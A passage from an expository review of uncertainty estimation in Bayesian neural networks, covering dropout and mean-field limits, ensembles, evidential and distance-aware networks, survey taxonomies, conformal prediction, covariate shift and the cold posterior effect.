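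Osband and colleagues object that duplicating the data set leaves dropout's predictive distribution unchanged. In a linear model, the uncertainty also doesn't shrink as data accumulate if the dropout rate and the penalty on large weights stay fixed. Suppose one unit contributes 2 to the output and switches off half the time. Its contribution has a standard deviation of 1, whether the weight was learned from a hundred examples or a million. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate, but this spread depends on the dropout rate the user chose. Users can tune the rate or adjust the penalty to the size of the data set, but the method doesn't do this by itself.

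### What happens between two clusters of data

When the training inputs form two separate clusters, a network's predictions should be fairly certain within each cluster and less certain in the gap between them. Foong and colleagues asked whether mean-field Gaussians and dropout can represent this pattern, and then whether training finds such a solution when one exists.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they proved that the answer to the first question can be no. With dropout on the hidden units but not on the inputs, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input, so on a straight line between two points it never exceeds the larger of the variances at the ends. The limit for mean-field Gaussians is looser and applies to certain lines, such as those through the origin. At a point on such a line that is closer to the origin than both ends, the variance is at most the sum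 of the variances at the ends. If the standard deviation is 0.1 in each cluster, it can be at most 0.1 in the gap with dropout and 0.14 with a mean-field Gaussian, however wide the gap is.

The proof for dropout is short. With the first layer fixed, the output's variance is

$$\mathbb{V}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathbb{V}[w_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \mathbb{V}[b]$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, $w_i$ is its output weight and $b$ is a constant offset. Each $a_i$ is linear in $x$ plus a constant, so each squared term is convex, and so is their sum. The variances simply add up because the output weights are independent. Correlations could contribute negative terms and let the variance rise in the middle. Since the proofs concern only the family of distributions, no better optimiser or prior can help. The mean-field limit covers every method that uses such Gaussians, including diagonal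 Laplace, and it would also cover IVON on a network of this kind.

Mean-field inference and dropout can miss uncertainty that the exact posterior has. Foong and colleagues tested both on a data set with two clusters, and both were as confident in the gap between the clusters as at the clusters. The team also ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and computed the exact posterior for an infinitely wide network, which is a Gaussian process. These two results nearly coincided, and both showed markedly more uncertainty in the gap than near the data.

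Foong and colleagues proved the opposite result for networks with two hidden layers. Both families can then approximate any continuous mean and any continuous non-negative variance arbitrarily closely, as long as dropout is not applied to the inputs. A good approximation therefore exists, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

In experiments by Foong and colleagues, mean-field inference and dropout were often about ten times too confident between clusters of data, and adding layers didn't fix this. In one test, they started from a solution that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, and training on the variational objective removed it. This suggests that the objective is at least partly responsible. The experiments used small regression problems and networks 50 units wide, so they don't rule out better behaviour elsewhere. Foong and colleagues mention work by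 Farquhar and colleagues which argues that mean-field inference becomes less restrictive with depth. That work judged the approximation by its performance on image classification and by comparisons between weight distributions, so the two results are compatible.

Too little uncertainty in gaps in the data can harm active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label next, usually those it is most uncertain about. On data about ship engines, exact inference in the infinitely wide network had a test error of 0.12 when examples were chosen at random and 0.04 when the model chose them. For a mean-field network with one hidden layer, the error rose from 0.15 to 0.94, about as bad as always predicting the average, because the network repeatedly chose points at the outer edge and skipped whole clusters in the middle. With four hidden layers, its choices were about as good as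 random ones.

### SWAG and deep ensembles

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) approximates the posterior with a Gaussian fitted to weights recorded during training. After the network has more or less converged, training continues at a fairly high learning rate so that the weights keep moving around a low-loss region. SWAG records them at intervals and fits a Gaussian with a variance for each weight and a few directions of correlated movement. If five records of a weight are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, its mean is 1.0 and its standard deviation about 0.14. The method requires some extra training and storage for perhaps twenty copies of the weights, and each sample used for prediction needs its own pass through the network. A higher learning rate would make the weights move further and widen the Gaussian, even with the same data. The width therefore matches the posterior only if the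 learning rate happens to be right, and the Gaussian still describes only one low-loss region.

A deep ensemble covers several valleys of the loss surface by training the same architecture several times from different random starting weights and averaging the predictions. An ensemble of five takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single network, though the runs are independent and can go in parallel. Members that end up in different valleys may compute different functions, and a single Gaussian loses this disagreement. The ensemble loses the spread within each valley, since every member is a single point.

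Researchers disagree about whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian. Izmailov and colleagues think it is wrong to treat them as a non-Bayesian alternative. They compared the predictions of several methods with those of their long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs. Deep ensembles came about as close as stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics and closer than mean-field inference, even though mean-field inference is more explicitly Bayesian. On this view, an approximation of the posterior predictive should be judged by its predictions.

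However, ensemble training doesn't give the members their posterior weights. In the earlier example with two weight settings, the posterior predictive was 0.78. An ensemble with one member at each setting would count their predictions of 0.9 and 0.3 equally and report 0.60. Training more members doesn't help, because their average approaches whatever mixture the starting weights and the optimiser produce. The members are also unlike typical posterior samples, because they sit near the centres of their peaks. In a Gaussian with a million dimensions and a standard deviation of 0.01 in each, nearly all the probability lies at a distance of about 10 from the centre. Daxberger and colleagues group ensembles with dropout and SWAG as methods that need much more computation, perform poorly or have an unsatisfying Bayesian interpretation, but don't say which fault applies to which method.

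Both views of ensembles can be right. An ensemble can approximate the posterior predictive distribution well on the problems where someone has checked, but unlike Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, it isn't guaranteed to converge to that distribution with more compute. The microcanonical method of Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues combines the two, using an ensemble to find low-loss regions and a sampler to explore each one.

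### Estimates from a single pass

Averaging over networks slows down prediction, which is a problem when predictions have to be fast. Izmailov and colleagues used 50 networks in their deep ensembles, and the IVON experiments used 64 samples. Some methods avoid the averaging by dropping the distribution over the weights.

An evidential network has one set of weights, but it outputs a distribution over class probabilities. For each of $K$ classes it produces a non-negative number $e_k$, the amount of evidence for that class. Setting $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ and $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$ defines a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. The expected probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k / S$, and $K/S$ serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. With two classes and no evidence, the predicted probability of each class is 0.5 and the uncertainty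 is 1. With 98 units of evidence for each class, the prediction is still 0.5 but the uncertainty is about 0.01, so a single forward pass can distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence.

The main objection is that the training data contain labels but no target for the amount of evidence. If the loss scores only the expected probabilities, then $\alpha = (9, 1)$ and $\alpha = (900, 100)$ get the same loss, since both predict 0.9. If the loss averages the log loss over the Dirichlet distribution, more evidence always scores better for the same prediction, and training would increase it without limit. Designers therefore add a penalty on evidence, and the strength of that penalty largely determines the network's reported uncertainty. For inputs unlike the training data, the loss on the training labels doesn't determine what the evidence should be.

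Distance-aware networks base their uncertainty on an input's distance from the training data. In one design, the network computes features of the input and measures their distance to the typical features of each class. In another, a Gaussian process replaces the last layer. This design keeps a posterior over the output function but not over the hidden weights. If the Gaussian process has a prior variance of 1 and is fitted to one noise-free example, its variance is 0 at that example, 0.63 at a distance of one length scale (the distance over which the function typically changes), and almost 1 at three length scales.

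All this happens in feature space, and an ordinary classifier may map an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one, because it learned to discard information that didn't help separate the training classes. Designers counter this by limiting how much each layer can stretch or shrink distances. Suppose each layer adds a correction to its input, and the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most half the distance between those inputs. The layer then multiplies that distance by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. After ten such layers the factor can range from about 0.001 to 58, so the guarantee weakens quickly with depth.

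The more basic objection is that distance between inputs is a poor measure of how unfamiliar they are. Shifting a photograph a few pixels to the left can change nearly every pixel value without changing the content, while adding a small object to an otherwise familiar road changes very few. A network that preserved pixel distances would treat the shifted photograph as more unfamiliar than the one with the added object. For the method to work, the features have to ignore changes like the shift and preserve changes like the added object, but the network learns which changes to ignore from the training classes alone.

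## What do the surveys of these methods conclude?

Surveys of Bayesian neural networks agree that nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of useful size. They disagree about what to use instead, and about whether a distribution over weights is worth the effort. Some of this disagreement comes from their different aims. The surveys from 2020 explain Bayesian methods to newcomers, while later ones compare those methods with ensembles, evidential networks and other alternatives.

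### The case the early surveys made

Goan and Fookes wrote for both statisticians and machine-learning researchers, hoping to bring the two fields closer together. They consider ordinary networks unsuitable for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, because the networks are overconfident and people can't interpret their decisions. They expect Bayesian statistics to help with both problems, but they have less reason to expect help with interpretation. If the sampled networks disagree about an X-ray, a doctor learns that the prediction is uncertain, but not which part of the image caused the disagreement. He, Jiang and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning* that very few techniques try to explain why a prediction is uncertain.

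Jospin and colleagues wrote a tutorial that covers the steps from choosing an architecture and a prior to training and testing the network. They state that Bayesian neural networks are better calibrated than ordinary ones and can learn from small data sets without overfitting. They also recommend Bayesian neural networks for online learning, where new data keep arriving and the posterior from one batch becomes the prior for the next. But they acknowledge that most Bayesian neural networks used in practice rely on methods that are only approximately or implicitly Bayesian, because exact algorithms take too much computation.

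That admission weakens the other claims, since a benefit of the exact posterior may be lost in the approximation. Suppose a network with a single weight learns online. After the first batch, the exact posterior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the second batch alone gives an estimate of 3, also with a variance of 1. The correct update moves the mean to 1.5. If the approximation had reported a variance of 0.02 after the first batch, as the mean-field Gaussian did in the earlier two-weight example, the update would move the mean only to 0.06, so the new data would have almost no effect.

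The claim about small data sets is also disputed. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) lists small data sets as an open problem because most methods for estimating uncertainty are suited to large ones. Bayesian theory covers small data sets, but the posterior depends more on the prior when there is less data. Gillis and Trappenberg say the prior's effect on the posterior is still under-examined.

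Two other early works are mainly useful as guides to the literature. A 2021 review by Abdar and colleagues has a very large bibliography and covers both Bayesian methods and frequentist ones, which treat probability as a long-run frequency. He and colleagues criticise it for doing too little to compare the methods' strengths and weaknesses, as do Gillis and Trappenberg, who refer readers to a 2023 primer by Arbel and colleagues for the debates within the field.

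### Three ways to sort the same methods

Jospin and colleagues divide Bayesian methods by inference algorithm, into sampling and variational inference. This works well for readers who have already decided to use a Bayesian neural network, but most of the alternatives don't fit naturally into either group.

*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), by Gawlikowski and colleagues, sorts methods into four groups by how many networks they use and whether those networks are random. The first group uses a single deterministic network, and either the network outputs its own uncertainty estimate or an external method computes one. Bayesian methods use a network with random weights or units, and ensembles combine several deterministic networks. Test-time augmentation runs one network on several altered copies of the input, such as flipped or cropped versions of a photograph. This grouping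 gives engineers a rough idea of how much computation each method needs. Wenchong He and colleagues object that it doesn't show which kind of uncertainty each method captures.

He and colleagues therefore sort by the source of the uncertainty. They first posted their survey in 2023 and revised it for publication in ACM Computing Surveys in 2026. Its main groups are methods for data uncertainty (aleatoric), for model uncertainty (epistemic), and for both. They then trace model uncertainty to three gaps:

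- The trained network may differ from the best network with the same architecture, because the training data were limited or the optimiser was imperfect.
- The best network with that architecture may differ from the best possible function, because the architecture can't represent that function.
- The best function for the training population may differ from the best function for the population the model meets in use.

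A posterior over the weights addresses only the gap between the trained network and the best network with the same architecture. He et al. define model uncertainty as reducible with more training data, but more examples of the same kind would not make a straight line fit data that follow a curve or prepare the model for a different population. He et al. also concede that their types of model uncertainty can overlap.

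Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) classify the methods along two axes. The first is how a method produces its range of predictions: by training separate ensemble members, by sampling from an approximate posterior, or by calculating the predictive distribution directly. The second is how much of the network is involved: all of it, only the last layer on top of shared earlier layers, or a single deterministic network.

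The table shows where five methods belong in each system. For Gawlikowski and colleagues, the placements follow from their definitions.

| Method | Gawlikowski and colleagues | He and colleagues | Gillis and Trappenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | Bayesian | Model uncertainty: weights | Posterior sampling, full network |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Bayesian | Model uncertainty: weights | Posterior sampling, full network |
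| Deep ensemble | Ensemble | Model uncertainty: architecture and training settings | Separate members, full network |
| Evidential network | Single deterministic | Model and data uncertainty | Direct calculation, single network |
| Network that measures distance to class centres | Single deterministic | Model uncertainty: unfamiliar inputs | Direct calculation, single network |

He and colleagues separate evidential networks from distance-based ones because the two were designed for different purposes, even though both use the same number of forward passes. Their placement of deep ensembles is less convincing. They describe ensembles whose members share an architecture, ensembles of different architectures, and ensembles trained on different samples of the data, but put them all in one category. The usual deep ensemble is of the first kind and can't show that its architecture is unsuitable,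 whereas an ensemble of different architectures could, at least in part.

A method's category also reflects how people normally use it more than what it can do. He and colleagues note that Bayesian neural networks and ensembles can also capture data uncertainty with minor changes. A classifier with softmax outputs needs almost no changes, since the entropy decomposition gives both data and model uncertainty from the same set of predictions.

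### What the surveys recommend

Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard. In their view, the best uncertainty estimates come from methods that cover several separate low-loss regions, and those methods all require training or storing several members. But they also rank some distance-aware networks in the top tier for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, even though these networks need only one pass per prediction.

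He and colleagues call distance-aware networks simple and efficient but are more cautious about them, because distances between learned features may not reflect how similar the inputs are. The networks can still rate highly on existing benchmarks, since their features may separate the unfamiliar images in a test set well but fail on those a particular user encounters.

The survey by He and colleagues matches methods to tasks. They consider Bayesian networks, ensembles and distance-based methods suitable for detecting unfamiliar inputs. For active learning they favour Bayesian networks and ensembles, since labelling an example that is merely noisy teaches the model little. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, they advise estimating both kinds of uncertainty, because randomness in the environment affects how risky an action is, while ignorance about a situation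 is a reason to explore it.

This advice is too general for choosing a method. In the ship-engine experiment by Foong and colleagues, active learning worked well with exact inference and badly with a shallow mean-field network, although both methods are Bayesian and estimate epistemic uncertainty.

Methods are also hard to rank because nobody knows the correct uncertainty for a real input. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* gives this lack of ground truth as a reason existing methods are hard to validate. For example, researchers can use a photograph's label to check a model's prediction, but not to check its estimate of 0.3 bits of epistemic uncertainty. They have to use indirect tests, such as whether uncertain predictions are wrong more often, and a method can do well on one test and badly on another.

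Gillis and Trappenberg add that surveys should judge the method that produces a set of predictions separately from the measure that summarises them. Researchers can score the same ensemble by its total entropy, its mutual information or the average difference between pairs of members. If one study uses an ensemble with mutual information and another uses dropout with total entropy, a difference in their results could come from either choice. Methods that calculate the predictive distribution directly are harder to compare this way, because they provide only their own built-in measure unless someone samples from them.

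### Sets of probabilities instead of distributions

Some researchers doubt that a probability distribution is the right way to represent ignorance. One alternative is a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions with no claim about which is more likely. For a question with two possible answers, it can be an interval, as when a doctor says that the probability of disease is between 0.2 and 0.6.

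A uniform distribution over the interval from 0.2 to 0.6 implies that the probability of disease is as likely to lie between 0.2 and 0.3 as between 0.5 and 0.6. Someone who knows only the limits has no basis for that claim. The interval alone doesn't imply it, but may not settle a decision. If the doctor would treat the patient whenever the probability exceeds 0.3, the interval supports either choice, so the doctor needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case. With a distribution, the doctor could average over it to get a single probability.

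*Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes networks that predict a lower and an upper probability for each class, which requires only twice as many output units. A Bayesian version uses credal sets over both the weights and the predictions, but it takes about as much computation as an ensemble of Bayesian networks. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared sets with distributions and concluded that a meaningful comparison is possible, although the two seem incommensurable. Some of the same researchers also reviewed the wider field in *A Review of Uncertainty Representation and Quantification in Neural Networks* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2026).

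Other alternatives come from theories of belief. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) groups evidential networks with fuzzy and rough networks. Fuzzy networks allow an object to belong partly to a category, while rough networks separate the cases that certainly belong to a category from those that only might. In such a survey, the Bayesian posterior is one of several ways to represent uncertainty, whereas Goan and Fookes start from the posterior and ask how best to approximate it.

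### Do large models need Bayesian methods?

The best-known recent defence of the Bayesian approach is a 2024 position paper by Papamarkou and colleagues, *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*. They argue that deep-learning research concentrates on accuracy with large image and language data sets and neglects other important areas, such as uncertainty, active learning, continual learning and scientific data. They think Bayesian methods have advantages in all of these. They acknowledge that Bayesian methods still face obstacles, and suggest combining these methods with large pretrained models.

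He and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that Bayesian networks usually require too much computation to be feasible in practical applications. *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* likewise lists large data sets, complex architectures and real-time use as continuing difficulties.

The word "infeasible" is too broad. In their own comparison table, He and colleagues rate variational inference and the Laplace approximation as practically efficient for large models, and dropout as scalable. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is infeasible for most users, but training with IVON takes about as much computation as ordinary training, even for a large language model.

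It is harder to establish whether computationally practical approximations provide the benefits that Papamarkou and colleagues have in mind. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that these approximations often differ substantially from the reference posteriors computed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The advantages of the exact posterior therefore don't justify using an approximation in a large model, since nobody will be using the exact posterior. A good argument would need to compare the approximation with alternatives given the same amount of computation, such as a small ensemble or a single network with temperature scaling.

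### Attackers and guarantees

The two recent surveys, by He and colleagues and by Gillis and Trappenberg, contain little about attackers. He and colleagues discuss neither adversarial perturbations nor robustness certificates. They cite two papers with adversarial attacks in the title, but one is cited for detecting unfamiliar inputs and the other as an example of uncertainty estimation on graphs. Gillis and Trappenberg have sections on calibration, distribution shift, out-of-distribution detection and selective prediction, but none on attacks or certificates. In a position paper on uncertainty in AI, however, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues write that AI models consistently fail to make robust enough predictions on unfamiliar or adversarial data, and that current methods for estimating uncertainty have serious limitations.

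He and colleagues do cover one kind of formal guarantee, which comes from conformal prediction. This method turns a model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability:

$$P\bigl(y \in C(x)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here $C(x)$ is the set of answers for input $x$, and $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate. In a common version, the software takes 99 held-out examples and scores each as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. For 90% coverage, it uses the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. If that score is 0.7, every later set includes all classes with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 to three diseases for a scan, the set contains the first two.

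The guarantee holds for any model, including a badly calibrated one, but it is an average over inputs. If 80% of patients are easy cases and their sets always contain the right disease, the sets for the other 20% can omit it half the time and overall coverage will still be 90%. The guarantee also requires the held-out examples and the new inputs to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, as when all are random draws from the same population. An attacker who searches for inputs that make the model fail violates this condition.

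## Are the uncertainty estimates reliable when nobody is attacking?

When a Bayesian neural network is confidently wrong, its approximation of the posterior may be poor, or its model may be. A poor approximation leaves out networks that the exact posterior contains, as mean-field inference does in the gap between clusters of data. With a poor model, the prior, the likelihood or the architecture leads Bayes' rule to a posterior that predicts badly. More computation can repair a poor approximation but not a poor model, and may even make a poor model's predictions worse by bringing them closer to those of the exact posterior. Benchmark scores don't distinguish these faults, because they compare predictions with labels and not with the exact posterior predictive.

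### A near-exact posterior on clean and corrupted images

The long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues come closest to separating flaws in the model from errors in approximating its posterior. If their 720 sampled networks represent the posterior well, any failure of the averaged predictions must come from the model. They trained every method on the same 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. They left out data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images, because the altered copies don't fit any proper likelihood.

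They then tested the methods on clean images and on CIFAR-10-C, which contains copies of the same test images damaged by effects such as noise, blur and pixelation. They used 16 kinds of damage, each at five intensities. In the table, agreement is the percentage of images for which a method's top class matches that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The agreement figure for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo itself compares one chain with the other two.

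| Method | Accuracy, clean | Agreement, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6 | 94.0 | 70.9 | 86.0 |
| Single trained network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3 | 91.5 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
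| Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, cyclical steps | 89.6 | 92.7 | 76.4 | 80.9 |

On clean images, the near-exact posterior beat the single network by six points and an ensemble of 50 by one. It had the best log-likelihood on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The methods differed less in calibration error. The single network was the worst and clearly overconfident, while the others were roughly level and tended to be slightly underconfident. Individual posterior samples were often far too confident. For some test images, the true class's probability swung between nearly 1 and nearly 0 along the chain, and only the average was sensible.

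On corrupted images the advantage disappeared. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo lost almost 19 points of accuracy, while the ensemble lost less than 12. Averaged over all corruption intensities, the near-exact posterior from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was about as accurate as a single network, and at high intensities it was worse. It also came last on log-likelihood, which, unlike accuracy, rewards appropriate doubt. Its poor results therefore can't be defended by saying that a model ought to be unsure about damaged images.

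The results for the two small-batch samplers in the table suggest that the model causes the problem, not the approximation. On corrupted images, the cyclical sampler matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo more closely than the other did but was less accurate. If the approximation were the cause, moving closer to the exact posterior should have improved accuracy. However, the evidence comes from small networks, and the chains may have missed part of the posterior.

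### Weights that the training data never constrain

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues explained the collapse in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) with an example from MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The corner pixels are always black, stored as zero. A first-layer weight attached to a corner pixel therefore multiplies zero in every training image and has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, Bayes' rule leaves that weight's distribution the same as the prior, and each sampled network gets a random value for it. This is harmless on clean test images, but when noise or fog brightens the corners, the random weights affect the predictions.

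Suppose a hidden unit receives 100 such pixels, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and fog raises every pixel to 0.5. The unit's input then shifts by a random amount that differs in each sampled network and has a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.1 × √100 = 0.5. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights drives these weights to zero, the peak of the prior, so fog in the corners doesn't change the unit's input.

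In a linear model, averaging over many networks cancels the random shifts, and the average prediction equals that of the peak. The shifts don't cancel in a ReLU unit, because it removes the negative ones and keeps the positive ones. If the unit's input was zero before the fog, its average output after the fog is about 0.2.

Dead pixels are only the simplest case. If two neighbouring pixels have the same value in every training image, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior. More generally, suppose every training input satisfies a linear equation $\sum_i c_i x_i = c_0$, scaled so that the squares of all the constants add up to 1. Give the weights $w_i$ and the offset $b$ of a first-layer unit independent Gaussian priors with variance $\alpha^2$. Then

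$$\sum_i c_i w_i - c_0 b \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^2)$$

under the posterior as well as the prior. A test input that breaks the equation exposes the prediction to this random quantity. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter all over the image, so a dead corner pixel does no harm there, but a linear pattern shared by all filter-sized patches has the same effect.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues checked the mechanism by looking at directions in which the MNIST images hardly vary. The sampled weights had almost exactly the spread of the prior along these directions, while the ordinarily trained weights were close to zero. Noise added along the 50 directions of least variation worsened the Bayesian network's performance and barely affected the ordinary network's. Noise along the 50 directions of most variation affected both about equally. These results are good evidence for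 the mechanism because the theory predicts which noise should harm the Bayesian network's performance more.

Bayesian networks can lose a lot of accuracy when images are corrupted. The 20-layer Bayesian network was over five percentage points more accurate than the single network on clean CIFAR-10 images, but on the most heavily pixelated ones it was right 44% of the time and the single network 69%. A convolutional network trained on MNIST with a heavy-tailed prior fell to the level of guessing under fog and extra brightness, while an ensemble of ten stayed above 90%. Results on new datasets were more mixed. On STL-10, which shares nine classes with CIFAR-10, the Bayesian network beat a single network but remained well behind the ensemble.

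Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is near a peak of the posterior, where the weights that the data don't constrain are close to zero. Dropout and SWAG also build on ordinary training. So part of these methods' robustness comes from leaving out part of the posterior, and a more faithful approximation would lose that robustness.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a different prior as a remedy. They give the first-layer weights a Gaussian prior with covariance $\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is small. In directions where the training inputs don't vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so the weights stay near zero. The prior uses the training images but not their labels. It made the Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles, particularly on noisy images, but they were still worse than a single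 network on images with altered contrast.

The same account predicts trouble with very small training sets, because more combinations of pixels will be constant by chance. In such a test, the Bayesian network could do worse than the single network. Jospin and colleagues had listed learning from small data sets as a strength of the Bayesian approach.

### The cold posterior effect

An earlier result had cast doubt on the posterior even for familiar data. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that predictions improve if one artificially sharpens the posterior with a temperature $T$ below 1:

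$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \bigl(p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\bigr)^{1/T}$$

At $T = 1$ this is Bayes' rule. At $T = 1/5$ it treats the data as if every example had occurred five times, and also narrows the prior. As $T$ goes to zero, only the highest peaks remain. In the example with two weight settings, whose posterior probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 squares these numbers and rescales them to 0.94 and 0.06. The predicted probability of disease rises from 0.78 to 0.86, closer to the 0.9 of the single best setting. (Temperature scaling is a different operation, which leaves the weights alone.)

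Wenzel and colleagues used a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a small text network on IMDB. At $T = 1$, the averaged predictions were worse than those of one ordinarily trained network. Temperatures below 1/10 improved the predictions considerably on CIFAR-10, and the best range on IMDB was roughly 0.01 to 0.2. They found that many successful Bayesian networks in earlier papers had used some form of cooling, in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published deep network that performed well at $T = 1$.

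If the prior and likelihood are right, Bayes' rule gives the best predictions on average, so cooling shouldn't help. Wenzel and colleagues first checked whether errors in their small-batch sampler explained why it did. The sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small synthetic problems, and cooling helped on the real problems at every batch size from 32 to 256. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) gives a more direct argument, citing work by Adlam and colleagues on Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula. Even there, cooling can help if the model assumes more noise than the data contain. Cooling can therefore help without bad sampling, and the remaining possible causes are the data augmentation, the likelihood and the prior.

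Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran Wenzel's code with data augmentation switched off, and the effect vanished. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues explain why augmentation matters in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022). If the sampler is given ten versions of each photograph but scales the total likelihood to the number of original photographs, each version counts as a tenth of an example. The likelihood is then too soft, and the networks underfit. Cooling restores some of the lost weight. Noci and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly how much weight would be right, because ten crops of one photograph contain more information than one photograph but much less than ten different photographs.

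**The likelihood.** A regression model has a noise variance that its designer can set, but the softmax likelihood has no such setting. Kapoor and colleagues show what this implies if one ignores the prior over weights and starts from a uniform distribution over the class probabilities. After one label with temperature $T$ and $C$ classes, the expected probability of the labelled class is

$$\frac{1 + 1/T}{C + 1/T}$$

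For CIFAR-100 at $T = 1$, the model assigns a probability of only 2/101, or about 2%, to the label of an image it has just been trained on. At $T = 0.01$, the probability is about 50%. Real networks are less extreme because the prior over weights ties the predictions for different images together. But the calculation shows that the standard model can assume a lot of label noise, whereas CIFAR has essentially none.

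A related explanation is data curation. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) considers a data set that includes an image only if several labellers agree on it. If each of three labellers would independently call an image a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1, they all say "cat" 72.9% of the time and all say "dog" 0.1% of the time, so the labels that remain are much cleaner than any one labeller's. The correct likelihood is then the usual one cubed, which resembles a temperature of 1/3. However, without augmentation, Noci and colleagues found no cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 or the house-number images, although people had curated both sets. They could produce the effect with neural networks as labellers, but only when they filtered the test images in the same way as the training images.

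**The prior.** Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from their Gaussian prior and found that a typical one put nearly all the CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes, which doesn't match what people believe about photographs. Changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect. The prior matters more when there is less data, so Noci and colleagues varied its influence by training on random subsets of the house numbers. Even without augmentation, cooling helped on subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 images, and it helped more on smaller ones.

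Noci and colleagues concluded that curation, augmentation and the prior can each produce the effect alone, so no simple fix is likely. Kapoor and colleagues give augmentation a larger role and dispute one of the counterexamples. Wenzel and colleagues saw the effect on IMDB without augmentation, but Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues got their best accuracy and log-likelihood on that dataset at $T = 1$. The two teams used different priors, with variances of 1 and 1/40, which may explain their disagreement.

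Later work has identified underfitting as a common element in these explanations. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that a wrong model leads to a cold posterior effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits the data. It also shows that a cooled posterior is the exact posterior of a different model, with another prior and likelihood, so tuning the temperature can be seen as choosing a better model.

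Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, tried to get the benefit of a cold posterior at $T = 1$. They used a prior that directly favours confident predictions, with its density capped so that the posterior is a valid distribution. This nearly matched the cold posterior's performance. Widening the Gaussian prior over the weights doesn't work, because it makes networks drawn from the prior more confident but confidence after training depends almost entirely on the temperature.

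The dispute has narrowed since 2020 but continues. *Position* attributes much of the effect to augmentation and to the likelihood used in classification. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a reason to question both priors and inference, and cites an argument that augmentation doesn't explain it in every model. The effect also occurs outside image classification. In *Priors Matter* (2025), programs that learned to play small video games did better at lower temperatures, averaged over 50 runs. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves that temperature hardly affects predictions once the sample is moderately large, but the proof requires the data to have narrowed the posterior, which may never happen in a network with more weights than examples.

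Data augmentation is too useful for most practitioners to give up. Wenzel and colleagues trained a single 20-layer network with augmentation that reached 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo average without augmentation reached 89.6% and took much more computation. People who use augmentation with a Bayesian network will therefore usually tune a temperature. The width of the posterior then depends partly on which temperature scored well on held-out data, which normally comes from the same population as the training data.

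### Comparisons of practical methods

Most benchmarks compare computationally practical methods by their predictions, not by how closely they approximate the exact posterior. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison under distribution shift. They measured how accuracy and calibration on classification tasks changed as the test data moved further from the training data. Both got worse as the shift increased, and a method's calibration on familiar data was a poor predictor of its calibration on shifted data. Deep ensembles performed best overall under shift.

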